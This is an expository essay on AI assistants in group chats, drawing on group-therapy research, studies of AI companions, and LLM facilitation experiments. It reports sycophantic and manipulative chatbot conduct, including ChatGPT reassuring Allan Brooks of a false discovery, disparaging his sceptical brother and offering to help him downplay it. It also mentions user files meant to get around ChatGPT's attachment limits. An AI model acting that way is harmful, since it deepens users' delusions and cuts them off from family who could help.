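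Adding AI advisers can thus supply the disagreement that a group of like-minded friends may lack, but not facts that none of the systems has. For example, five assistants debating a notice period can only discuss contracts in general unless someone shows them the contract.

### When another person adds something

Independence doesn't require people to avoid discussion. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) describes earlier findings that small human groups can reach better estimates by talking. Those findings also show that averaging several groups' agreed estimates is more accurate than averaging the estimates of people who never spoke. In the paper's experiments with language models, groups of different models also gained from discussion, but groups of copies of one model didn't. Discussion seems to help when people bring different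 information or make different mistakes.

Discussion can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to judge scientific and technical claims after reading arguments by AI systems. When judges discussed their verdicts, their accuracy stayed about the same (63% before and 62% after), but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. A group that discusses an assistant's advice may therefore feel that it has checked the advice when it hasn't.

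Differences in confidence can still be useful. Carro and colleagues also had judges vote separately and gave more weight to the more confident judges. Accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after the vote, although some of that gain came from the debate itself. This method works if confident people are more often right, as they were after these debates. It would work less well if a private chat with a flattering assistant had made Ruth confident and her confidence had swayed Owen.

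The person who notices an AI system's mistake may also be the least confident member of the group. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), AI facilitation helped groups share what individual members knew.

Sharing a task can weaken each person's sense of responsibility for it. This diffusion of responsibility is the usual explanation of the bystander effect. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when they had to spot brief flashes on a screen. People can also shift some of the responsibility to an automated aid. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

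Chiang and colleagues asked participants to divide the blame for wrong decisions between themselves, the algorithm and any teammates. Relative to an equal share, people in groups blamed themselves about as much as people who had worked alone. But an equal share is half the blame for someone working alone with the algorithm and a third for someone who also has one teammate (the researchers used a third for all groups, including those with three people). So even if nobody shirks, each member of a group takes less of the blame. Making one person responsible for checking the assistant's work might be more effective than asking everyone to do it, although none of these experiments tested that.

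A group can also lose this protection before the conversation starts. If Ruth and Owen each ask an assistant about the notice period on the way home, they may both arrive believing that it is one month and take their agreement as confirmation. Using assistants from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together.

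A standard formula converts this correlation into a rough number of independent advisers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With n = 3 models and r = 0.77, the result is about 1.2 independent advisers, so averaging all three is only slightly better than asking one. Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.2, three people would count as about 2.1 independent advisers. The difference between models and people may be exaggerated, because Spiro measured each model's error against the same yes-or-no outcome, and a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

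Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to forecasters on the website Metaculus after ChatGPT's release. But these forecasters were far more accurate than the models and had less reason to copy them. The test also had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The result is therefore weak evidence that friends who all consult the same assistant before they talk would avoid picking up its errors.

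## What group therapy shows about dependence on a helper

Ruth and Owen can correct a wrong notice period by reading their contract. It is harder to tell whether Ruth has begun to depend on the assistant, because dependence develops over weeks or months and she may not notice it. The closest human precedent is group therapy, in which patients bring their troubles to one therapist in front of others who also want that therapist's help.

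Pratt, a Boston physician, usually gets the credit for starting group therapy in 1905, with weekly classes for about twenty-five tuberculosis patients. According to *Group Therapy and the Encounter Group* (Yalom, 1995), Pratt wrote the patients' weight gains on a blackboard, and those who were doing well gave testimonials. The method spread during the Second World War, when the military had too many psychiatric patients for its few trained staff. Like group mode, it caught on largely because it was practical. Therapists then had to work out how the presence of other patients changed each patient's relationship with the therapist.

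### Why a group might loosen the bond

A patient whose father was hard to please may become desperate for the therapist's approval. This is an example of transference. Therapists have debated whether a group dilutes it since at least 1950, when Slavson, a pioneer of group therapy, published *Analytic Group Psychotherapy*.

The simplest argument that a group dilutes dependence on the therapist is that the therapist has limited attention. *Individual vs. Group Psychotherapy* (Seebeck, Whitcomb and Burlingame, 2017) compares a 50-minute individual session with a 90-minute group session. If eight patients share the 90 minutes equally, each gets about 11 minutes. This argument hardly applies to an AI assistant, which can answer eight people at length within a minute while having a private conversation with one of them.

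A group also gives patients more people to have feelings about. The Group Analytic Society's *Transference in Group Analysis* cites a list of four targets for those feelings: the therapist as a father, the group as a mother, the other members as siblings, and the outside world. This could happen in a group chat too, where some of Ruth's anger with Owen for not washing up may be about a brother who didn't wash up either.

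Group members also see the therapist differently from one another. The American Mental Health Foundation's *Theoretical Foundations of Group Psychotherapy—I, Part 2*, an essay by a practising group therapist, reports that when one patient relives an old conflict, other members, who are less caught up in it, recognise the distortion and readily point it out. If Ruth wrote in the shared chat that only the assistant really understood her, Owen could reply that the assistant had said much the same to him.

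Members can also begin to do the therapist's work for each other. The American Mental Health Foundation's *The Foundations of Psychodynamic Group Therapy, Part 2* describes a patient, Peter, who complained that he couldn't trust women and recalled a mother and sister who were always ready to jump on him. Another patient, Kay, asked whether anyone in the room reminded him of them. Peter named Jane and told her she was like a tight spring that might suddenly snap at him. Kay, rather than the therapist, had prompted him to connect his family with someone in the room.

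But many psychoanalysts saw dilution as a drawback. Freud wanted the patient's old conflicts to reappear in treatment as strong feelings that the patient took to be about the present, so that the analyst could work on them directly. He called this a transference neurosis. Slavson and the British group analyst Foulkes both thought at first that groups were poorly suited to working through one. According to the Foundation's essay, both changed their minds, although Foulkes still held that a transference neurosis doesn't develop in pure form in a group, and that therapists can't work through it there in as much detail as in individual analysis. The title of Ethan's *The Question of the Dilution of Transference in Group Psychotherapy* (1978) suggests that the matter was still open almost thirty years after Slavson's book.

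Therapists also disagreed about where patients direct their feelings. Hulse, another group therapist, thought patients' feelings about one another were displaced from the therapist. If he was right, a patient who is angry with another member may be no less involved with the therapist than before. The Foundation's essay also says that groups go through periods of very strong emotion, which other members' involvement magnifies but which seldom last long. If so, a group may shorten these periods more than it weakens them.

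The essay also describes therapists who saw the same patients both in a group and alone. Working on transference in the group didn't stop a transference neurosis from developing in the private sessions. By analogy, group mode may be a poor safeguard for people who also talk to the assistant alone, because the group conversations may do little to weaken a bond formed in private.

### When the whole group wants a leader

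The psychoanalyst Wilfred Bion began taking groups at the Tavistock Clinic in London in 1948. His *Experiences in Groups* (2003 edition) describes sitting down with eight or nine people and declining to tell them what to do. They had heard that he knew a lot about groups, and they thought he was holding back to provoke them. A Mr X stepped in and asked the others why they had come, but they soon became irritated with him too. Then a Mr Q suggested that Bion must have good reasons for behaving as he did, and the tension lifted at once.

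Bion concluded that the group couldn't face its own tensions without believing in "some sort of God who is fully responsible for all that takes place". He called this pattern the dependency assumption. *Primaire taak en basic assumpties* (ProConsult, 2016), a Dutch text on group behaviour, quotes his definition, in which members behave as if they had met so that a leader could keep them safe and supply their "nourishment, material and spiritual".

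Bion's group is a counterexample to the dilution argument, which relies on members correcting one another's view of the therapist. Its members arrived with the same hearsay about him and held on to it together even when his behaviour contradicted it. He noticed that they accepted assumptions as facts and used almost no critical judgment. Friends who add an AI assistant to their chat have often heard the same things about it too, from its maker or the news.

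This is Bion's own account of groups he ran, and he admitted that he might have provoked the reaction, although he doubted it. Flores, who wrote on group therapy for addiction, raised a similar objection in a passage included in Seba Health's collection of extracts, *Dependency Basic Assumption*. He argued that a passive, quiet leader is more likely to bring out such behaviour. Bion was an extremely passive leader, while an AI assistant answers almost anything straight away.

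An assistant isn't necessarily safer than a therapist like Bion. The members of Bion's group wanted someone to take charge, and he frustrated them until they had to look at that wish. A group whose assistant plans the holiday, divides the bills and settles the arguments may never notice that it has the same wish. Bion found the wish surprisingly strong, and *Leadership Hunger in a Therapy Group* similarly observes that a group's feeling for its leader can go well beyond what the leader's personality or usefulness would explain.

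Bion also noticed that something other than a person can take the leader's place. In a passage that Seba Health reproduces, a dependent group treats the record of its history as a "bible" and appeals to it when a new idea threatens to change the group. An assistant that remembers everything in a channel could be both the leader and the bible. Bion also described how a few members may interpret the leader for everyone else. In a chat, one of them might be the friend who always writes the prompts and explains what the assistant meant.

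Using an assistant isn't always unhealthy. *The 'Work Group'*, a paper on Bion's theory, points out that he thought groups always operate in two ways at once. One is devoted to the task, and the paper argues that later writers have paid too much attention to the other. Friends who ask an assistant for train times are mostly doing a task. It would be more worrying if they could no longer choose a restaurant without it.

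Dilution and Bion's dependency can happen in the same group. Ruth might feel less personally attached to the assistant because she shares it, while the flat as a whole gets used to letting it decide things. A test that measured only her feelings for the assistant would miss the group's growing reliance on it.

### Comparing the two kinds of treatment

Patients treated in groups generally do no worse than patients treated alone. We would expect them to do worse if a strong bond with the therapist were essential to recovery and groups greatly weakened it. Seebeck and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis, led by Burlingame, of 67 studies that offered both formats. In 46 of them, patients received the same treatment either alone or in a group. There was no difference on the symptoms that the treatment targeted, and the results varied little from study to study. *Recent Developments in Group Psychotherapy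 Research* puts the effect size for these comparisons (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation) at −0.01, which is practically zero.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Are individual and group treatments equally effective in the treatment of depression in adults?* (Cuijpers, van Straten and Warmerdam, 2008), was less favourable to groups. It combined 15 studies and found a small advantage of 0.20 for individual therapy at the end of treatment (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient from individual therapy would do better than one from group therapy about 56% of the time. Seebeck and colleagues argue that many older comparisons were unfair because the two formats also differed in their therapists, the number of sessions or the treatment itself. In the 21 studies where Burlingame's team knew that the treatments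 differed, researchers who favoured one format tended to find that it worked better.

These meta-analyses compare symptoms such as depression, so they don't show whether patients in groups found it easier to leave their therapist or make decisions without one. Outcomes could be equal because groups dilute nothing, or because they weaken the bond with the therapist and the other members make up for the loss. The dilution of transference is therefore a clinical theory, not a measured effect, and it can't support a claim that group mode reduces dependence by any particular amount.

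The evidence that members matter to each other is stronger. Yalom lists cohesion, the bond that holds a group together, among the features that strongly influenced how much people learned in encounter groups, which are groups for personal growth. He also describes a large 1991 survey of Americans in small groups, most of which were run by churches or formed around shared interests. In that survey, 86% said encouragement from other members was highly important to them, and 82% said the same of no longer feeling alone. People who get these things from one another have less reason to seek them from an assistant.

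But a group can encourage its members without correcting them. A source Yalom quotes found that members of self-help groups respond to each other's disclosures with more empathy and less scepticism than people in therapy do. A chat among close friends may be similar. It could ease Ruth's loneliness and still leave her certain that she was right about the pans.

### Harm in encounter groups

Encounter groups, which were popular in the 1960s and 1970s, encouraged honesty, confrontation and strong feeling. Most of their members were not patients, so they resemble people in a group chat more than therapy patients do. In a study published in 1973, Lieberman, Yalom and Miles placed 210 Stanford students in 18 encounter groups that each met for a total of 30 hours, and used another 69 students as controls.

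About a third of the participants improved and were still better six months later. Forty dropped out before attending half the meetings. The researchers counted sixteen, or 8%, as casualties, meaning the group had done them psychological harm that lasted at least six months.

In *What Is the Effect of Being in an Encounter Group?*, the psychologist Peter Smith disputed the comparison between that 8% and the 3% rate among controls. The researchers had counted controls as casualties only if they entered therapy, but had interviewed group members to find other kinds of harm. Seven of the 209 group members were both casualties and in therapy, which is also about 3%. The control rate is itself uncertain because it represents only two people out of 69. So the study doesn't prove that encounter groups harmed more students than ordinary student life would have.

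The differences between leaders are large and don't depend on the control group. The researchers hired experienced leaders from a range of schools but found that leaders' schools did little to predict their behaviour, so they sorted the leaders by behaviour. In groups led by "Energisers", who were forceful, charismatic and demanding, 17% of members were casualties and another 17% dropped out. With "Providers", who were caring and gentler, the figures were 3% and 8%. If these groups were of average size, the casualty rates represent roughly ten people and one person, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

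According to Smith, Energisers' groups were also the most enthusiastic when they finished. Six months later, a third of their members had changed their minds, and on average they thought less of themselves than before. Providers' members thought better of themselves and still thought well of the group. Enthusiasm for a helper right after a session is therefore poor evidence that the helper did people good, whether the helper is a charismatic leader or a flattering AI assistant.

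An AI assistant behaves more like a Provider than an Energiser. The study associated the best results with leaders who offered a lot of caring and a lot of explanation, and current assistants readily offer both. But Yalom's description of caring includes praise as well as warmth and concern. The results don't separate deserved from undeserved praise, so they can't show that a flattering leader is good for a group.

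Two of the groups had no leader at all. They followed tape-recorded instructions that encouraged warmth and support, which may be the nearest thing to a machine-led group from that period. Neither had any casualties. This is mildly encouraging, but if the true rate were 8% and the two groups had about 23 members between them, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing none:

0.92²³ ≈ 0.15

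A tape also gives everyone the same instructions whatever they say. It can't take Ruth's side, and Ruth's friends can't win it over.

The finding most favourable to group mode is that members noticed harm that leaders missed. Leaders recognised only two of the sixteen casualties, and the best way to find the casualties was to ask the other members, at the end, who had been hurt. An assistant may likewise fail to see that Ruth is relying on it too much, while her friends may see it easily. However, the students reported the harm because researchers asked them about it, and nobody in a chat among friends has the job of asking.

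Other members also did some of the harm. Several casualties reacted badly to attacks from the leader or the group, and their leaders had failed to protect them. A person who uses an assistant alone doesn't face this risk. If Ruth's friends attack Owen and the assistant goes along with them, he loses the one participant who might have told them to stop.

### Conditions that a chat may not have

Therapy groups may be safe because of arrangements beyond having several people talk to the same helper, such as screening people before admitting them. In the Stanford study, the casualties tended to arrive with low self-esteem, a poor opinion of other people and uncritical hopes for what the group would do for them, so a therapist might have spotted some of them in advance. Friends choose each other for other reasons, and anyone with an invitation link could join a ChatGPT group chat.

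A group of friends is more likely to have stable membership than a busy channel at work, but stability may matter less than one would expect. *Differential Effectiveness of Open Versus Closed Psychotherapy Groups*, a systematic review, found that open groups, which admit new members during treatment, reduce symptoms as much as closed groups. Members' sense of cohesion varied with the phase of treatment in closed groups and was steadier in open ones. Research on the question is scarce, according to the review, so this is a weak reason to worry less about who joins.

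Confidentiality is much harder to reproduce. Members of a therapy group normally agree not to repeat what they hear, and most of them don't share a life outside it. Yalom stresses that people can question their beliefs about themselves only if they feel safe from reprisals in the group. Ruth and Owen share a kitchen, and anyone in the chat can copy what she writes there, so Ruth may say less.

The largest difference is probably the trained leader. The American Group Psychotherapy Association's *Practice Guidelines for Group Psychotherapy* expect a leader to attend to each member, to the relations between members and to the group as a whole. Ordinary members seldom manage this on their own. Yalom thinks well of self-help groups, but he says that without a well-trained leader they rarely examine what is happening between their members in a useful way.

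An assistant could do part of this job. When Ruth asks whether she went too far, it could ask Owen how the week looked from his side before giving any opinion. AI facilitators in the group-decision study described earlier often addressed a particular member. A company could write this behaviour into the assistant's instructions. We don't know whether it would make people less dependent, but it would at least direct them back to each other, as Kay's question did for Peter.

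Neutrality would be harder to supply. The American Mental Health Foundation's *Theoretical Foundations of Group Psychotherapy—I, Part 1* explains that a therapist stays neutral because this shows the patient's transference most clearly. If a patient insists that a neutral therapist adores her, the therapist can help her see that the idea came from somewhere else. But if Ruth says that a sycophantic assistant always takes her side, she is largely right. Her friends would have less distortion to point out, and would have to persuade her that the assistant's approval is worth little.

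The Stanford groups also had a fixed end, after 30 hours. Some therapy continues for years, but patient and therapist can still prepare for it to end, and a patient who knows it will end has a reason to practise managing alone. An AI assistant stays in the chat until somebody removes it or the company withdraws the product. OpenAI ended ChatGPT's group chats in 2026, on a date unrelated to whether users were ready to do without them.

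## Attachment to an AI system that friends also talk to

Group therapy is only an indirect guide to what happens when friends share an AI assistant. Leonardo Borges, an engineer, provides a more direct example. During a two-week ski holiday in early 2026, he built a personal AI agent, an assistant that can act as well as talk. He called it Liv and added it to his friends' group chats, where several friends grew attached to it too.

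*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes two months in nine group chats, seven on WhatsApp and two on Signal, with fifteen to twenty people in all. It is an autoethnography, a study of a researcher's own experience. Borges recorded his reactions, went through about 16,000 messages from six of the groups and his private chat with Liv, and had twelve of the friends answer open-ended questions in writing.

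### Liv among friends

Liv had six features that Borges and Gill call identity markers: a human name (naming), a portrait (visual identity), a phone number among Borges's contacts (contact presence), a sense of humour modelled on his own (personality derivation), a place in his friends' chats (social co-presence) and a memory that lasted from one day to the next (persistence). They argue that together these markers lead people to treat an AI system as someone in their lives instead of as a tool, however capable the model is. Liv ran on Claude, and Borges had used Claude and other assistants for years without feeling this way about them.

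That comparison is weaker than it looks. Liv could phone a restaurant or buy a web address, and Claude couldn't do either in the chats Borges compared with Liv, so Liv was more useful as well as more personal. Borges also added the markers within weeks of each other, so we can't tell from his experience which of them mattered.

He suspects he became attached to Liv because other people talked to it too. In private, Liv was his assistant, but seeing others test it and joke with it "made her feel more real to me than any technical capability ever did". If having other people present diluted transference, a possibility therapists debated, he should have become less attached. This evidence is only one man's memory of how he felt about something he had made.

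The friends also became attached to Liv. One was upset when Liv didn't react to a photo of her baby. After an outage, another wrote to Liv "just checking you're okay", and later explained that they would never check on an app that way. A third said Liv was "still a bot" but predicted that the group would certainly notice if it disappeared. Borges and Gill call this spread of attachment "parasocial contagion", after the parasocial, or one-sided, relationships that viewers form with television presenters.

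Knowing how Liv worked didn't seem to prevent attachment. Two of the twelve respondents work on AI systems professionally, and Borges and Gill found the same kind of language and attachment across all levels of technical knowledge. One group existed only to test Liv's limits, and a respondent who had tested them aggressively still called Liv an "independent entity". When Borges discussed the technical details in one chat, a friend told him "you're ruining the magic". Members of a therapy group are supposed to point out each other's distortions, but this friend didn't want Borges to do that.

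Three of the twelve respondents later built their own agents. One named hers Balthazar, predicted a toxic relationship with him, and later said "it would be hard to let go now". She thought her dependence might have been extreme and unhealthy if she were younger. She comes closest to dependence of anyone in the study, but her attachment was to her own agent, not the shared one. Another respondent described a three-day-old agent as someone they had known for a long time. The group chat may have introduced them to personal use. Friends of an engineer might have built agents anyway, but this is some evidence against the hope that group mode will replace private use.

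One respondent also thought that agents were more sycophantic in groups than in private, "almost as if group dynamics play a role in the responses". Borges and Gill didn't check this impression against the messages, but it fits the possibility that a model in a group has more people to please.

The study has serious limits, most of which Borges and Gill acknowledge. Borges built the agent, owned its memory, chose the excerpts and coded them alone, and he now sells a subscription version called Liv4All. All the respondents were his friends, and the study doesn't cover anyone who declined to be in a chat with Liv or quietly left. It had no comparison group, such as friends who each had a Liv to themselves, and no scale for measuring attachment. So it can't show how often attachment spreads in a group, or whether people became more attached than they would have in private. It does show that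 the presence of other people is not enough to prevent attachment, because here attachment formed in front of the whole group.

### What the friends had agreed to

Sharing Liv with friends also meant sharing information about Borges. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group that Borges was free that day apart from a family call at 11 pm. Liv disclosed this as part of ordinary assistance, without any security breach. Friends soon tried to get gossip about Borges from Liv. It refused, but it also warned Borges that a file of notes from their private chats could leak if a group session loaded it.

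Information also flowed the other way. The mother had agreed to Liv's presence when Borges asked, and then she posted a photo of her baby. Nobody had told her that Liv could save messages, images and its inferences from them on a server that only Borges controlled, and she couldn't see what it kept. Borges and Gill conclude that consenting to an agent's presence is different from consenting to let it process and store what people say. They think people miss this difference because they are used to private chats with ChatGPT, where the memory is about the user, who can view it.

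The researchers ran into the same problem. Their first consent form covered the friends' written answers but not their chat messages, so before submitting the paper they asked for consent from the thirteen people whose messages they had used, and all thirteen agreed.

Memory matters for attachment as well as privacy, because it is one of the six markers and its failures upset people. When Liv forgot Borges's birthday, a friend reacted as if Liv had been rude. If Borges and Gill are right about the markers, a group assistant that forgets should leak less private information, and people should grow less fond of it, though nobody has tested this. Storage could also undo some of the benefit group mode might have. If Ruth learns that the assistant in the flatmates' chat keeps everything on Owen's account, she has one more reason to discuss her troubles with a private assistant instead.

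### A robot seal in the common room

Care homes have let groups share a companion machine for much longer. PARO, a robot baby seal developed at a Japanese research institute, moves its head and tail, recognises voices and has sensors under its fur. American regulators classify it as a medical device. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* covers 20 studies with 1,672 participants, and 16 of the studies used PARO.

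Pet robots have had moderately good results. The review *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* reports that the pet robots PARO and AIBO significantly reduced loneliness in controlled trials. In one trial, residents who spent time with PARO also communicated better with staff. Three of five trials of pet robots found small reductions in agitation, and the other two found no significant difference. Another review, *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, describes group sessions with PARO, led by trained nurses, in which residents with severe dementia had a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication.

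None of this shows that residents benefited because they shared the robot. In *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2025) placed PARO on a table in a communal area of Japanese group homes for an hour at a time. They randomly assigned homes to one or three sessions a week, so they were comparing amounts of exposure. According to *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, the first randomised trial compared one group that interacted with PARO and another that did something else. To learn whether company matters, researchers would have to compare residents who share a PARO with residents who each have one alone.

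A robotic seal like PARO could still bring people together by giving residents and staff something to talk about. Borges similarly noticed that his groups became more active after Liv joined, though he admits that this could be novelty. But PARO only makes seal noises, so it can't tell a resident that she is right and her daughter is wrong, and a session usually ends within the hour. Its record suggests that sharing a machine can be pleasant, but provides little evidence about flattery or dependence with an assistant that answers in fluent sentences at any time of day.

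### Groups that share the attachment

People who already have an AI partner sometimes look for others like themselves. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied the 1,506 top-ranked posts on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had more than 27,000 members at the time. Each member talks to an AI partner privately and then tells the others about it, so this isn't group mode. But it shows what a group can be like when everyone in it has the same kind of attachment.

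Members reported benefit more often than harm. About 25% of the sample reported a clear net benefit and 3% net harm, while 12.2% reported less loneliness and 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence. These figures don't show how AI partners affect people in general. An AI model classified the posts, and its labels matched a second model's only moderately well. Members whose relationships went badly may have left the forum, and a sample of top-ranked posts leaves out unpopular ones. *Technically Love* (2026) also notes that studies of this kind have tended to cover only a few communities.

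The forum gives its members real human company, but it also makes an AI partner easier to keep and gives them fewer reasons to give it up. Its weekly picture threads offer "No pressure. No judgment", and under its rules, members should report conflicts instead of confronting people. Experienced members write guides to preserving a partner's personality when OpenAI changes the model, including files meant to get around ChatGPT's limits on emotional attachment. Many members hide the relationship from family and friends, so the forum may be the only place where they can talk about it.

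The forum's moderators ban talk of whether AI systems are conscious, because in their experience it derails the discussion. The ban probably also makes members' shared affection for an AI system less likely to become a shared belief that it is conscious.

Other communities have no such rule. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, examines hundreds of Reddit accounts belonging to people who seemed to have lost themselves in conversations with chatbots. Gizmodo, summarising a Rolling Stone report that drew on Lopez's work, describes people on Discord and Reddit who share symbols and phrases from their chatbots and have built a kind of religion, "Spiralism", around them. Each member can point to others whose chatbots produced the same things. Similar models with similar training could easily produce similar symbols, so these matches may not be the independent confirmation they appear to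 be.

Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, worry about such communities and about "dyadic bubbles", in which one person and one AI system develop their own standards for what is true. They add that a bubble could contain several AI systems and only one human, which would describe a person chatting with several Bots. The paper proposes these ideas but doesn't test them. If these ideas are right, adding a friend to the conversation helps only if the friend keeps their own standards for what is true.

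### Company inside and outside a delusion

Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, that he had invented a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's banks. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation based on his full chat history, reports that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times and that it reassured him each time.

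On the first day, Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that their enthusiasm encouraged him. One of them, Louis, was drawn in too, and later told the Times he had been a little jealous. The friends also worried about Brooks, but there was the prospect of a fortune, and ChatGPT had written business plans that included jobs for them.

People who shared Brooks's excitement made things worse, and his sceptical older brother couldn't get through to him. The brother saw the change in Brooks during a visit and told him to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother suspected mania and that he was now "downplaying it to him". ChatGPT expressed sympathy, argued that his brother was mistaken, and offered to help write a humbler version of the story for his brother.

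A shared chat would have let the brother read what ChatGPT was saying about him and answer it. It would also have included Louis and the others, who outnumbered him four to one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a case in which a user showed a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that counted against its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger. In a private chat, the user has to relay other people's objections, and the AI system can respond without those people being able to reply.

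Brooks stopped believing in his discovery with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him that the chance it was real was close to zero. The Times says that Gemini came to the story fresh, but Milton reports that Brooks had consulted it earlier and that it had replied that if the theory worked he would be a modern-day Einstein. The second time, Brooks realised that his first questions had been leading and asked neutrally. An outsider can be useless if the believer tells the story in a way that invites agreement, and this presumably applies to friends as much as to chatbots.

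Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI, later helped found a support group called the Human Line. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that the group has about 200 members. Some have come out of what they call a "spiral", and others have watched a spouse or child go into one. They talk on Discord, and one member values the disagreement and slow replies there because ChatGPT had offered neither.

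The group had to learn how to avoid being drawn into its members' delusions. Harrison Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that in its early days, people in crisis joined and posted long AI-written messages about their discoveries or argued that their beliefs were true. Moderators now meet applicants by video before admitting them. They also give relatives a separate channel, because someone whose marriage ended over a chatbot can find it painful to hear others speak fondly of one. Newcomers read other members' introductions and find that dozens of strangers received the same supposedly unique revelation. Members of a Spiralist community would take the same resemblance as proof that the revelation was real.

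The organisers say they have most success with people who already have doubts. That makes it hard to know how much the group helps, since some of those people would have recovered without it, and nobody has compared its members with similar people who didn't join. It also suggests that such a group can't do much for someone who is still certain.

According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts, announced that they had been quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery or created a god. The bans may protect the forum, but the people removed lose contact with AI enthusiasts who don't believe their claims.

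### Who has a group to bring the AI into

Using multi-party deployment to reduce dependence assumes that the person at risk has friends to invite. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. People who had fewer relatives and friends they felt able to talk to about private matters were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to tell chatbots personal things.

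Smaller social networks are only weakly linked to using chatbots for companionship. In the study's model, people whose network was one standard deviation smaller were about three percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. Across the whole sample, 11.8% named it. Plenty of people with close friends also use chatbots for company. Single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to name companionship, so living with someone doesn't guarantee having someone to confide in. Ruth has a flatmate and two friends who would join a chat about greasy pans, but she might still have nobody she would tell that she dreads coming home.

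People who used chatbots mainly for companionship also reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't show that chatbots caused the loneliness, because it questioned people only once. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company, a possibility raised in the paper. The same explanation could account for the link between heavy use and loneliness in the four-week trial of 981 people.

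If friends protect people from whatever harm companionship use does, the link between companionship use and low well-being should be weaker among people with more friends. Zhang and colleagues found no significant sign of this, and a statistical comparison favoured the model without such an effect by about 6.5 to 1. The estimate is imprecise, though. For someone with an average network, companionship use was associated with well-being 0.22 lower on the study's scale. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a network one standard deviation larger runs from widening that gap by 0.14 to narrowing it by 0.28, which would be enough to close it. These friends were also not reading the chat, so the result is only weak evidence about friends who do.

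In the survey, people with more confidants had much higher well-being, however they used chatbots. This could bias later comparisons between people who use AI in groups and people who use it alone. People need friends to bring an assistant into a group chat, so group users would probably look happier and less dependent than solitary users even if using AI in a group had no effect.

People may be least willing to move a conversation into a group when it most needs a safeguard. In a subsample of 237 participants who donated their chats, 61% of the conversations in which people revealed the most about themselves involved emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Suppose only one in five people at risk had suitable friends and was willing to move such conversations into a group. If group mode halved the risk of dependence for those who did, the overall risk would fall by a tenth.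 Someone without suitable friends might find a group of strangers, as Brooks did in the Human Line, but its members help each other by talking without a chatbot.

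## Choosing the settings of a shared AI system

If Ruth and Owen keep an assistant in their chat, somebody has to decide whether it speaks before anyone asks, whom it answers, what it remembers from elsewhere, whether each of them can also message it alone, who may give it instructions, and whether it has a name and a personality. Researchers have tested some of these settings with live groups, but they mostly measured decisions and satisfaction, so any conclusion about flattery or dependence is an inference.

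### Whether it speaks unasked

An assistant that speaks only when someone calls on it can't interrupt, but it also can't help a group that hasn't noticed a problem. If Ruth and her two friends agree within a minute that Owen deserved it, none of them is likely to ask the assistant for the other side.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* provides the best evidence for speaking up. In its experiment, 414 participants worked by text chat in groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone had some facts that the others lacked, and each person's facts favoured a different candidate, so a group had to pool them to find the right one. A third of the groups had no help. The rest had AI facilitation that could sum up the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for another candidate when agreement came too quickly. All three members chose the right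 candidate in 56.5% of groups with facilitation and 32.6% without. The AI didn't have the candidates' ratings, so the improvement must have come from how people talked.

The researchers also had to stop the system from talking too much. After each new message, one model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be. If the best score was above 70, a second model wrote the message, which the system discarded if somebody had posted in the meantime. Raising the threshold reduces interruptions but makes the system more likely to stay silent while a group rushes to agree.

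*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a task with no right answer. In its two studies, 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities after five-minute chats. One study compared three models as facilitators, and the other compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made sure everyone was heard, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than without one.

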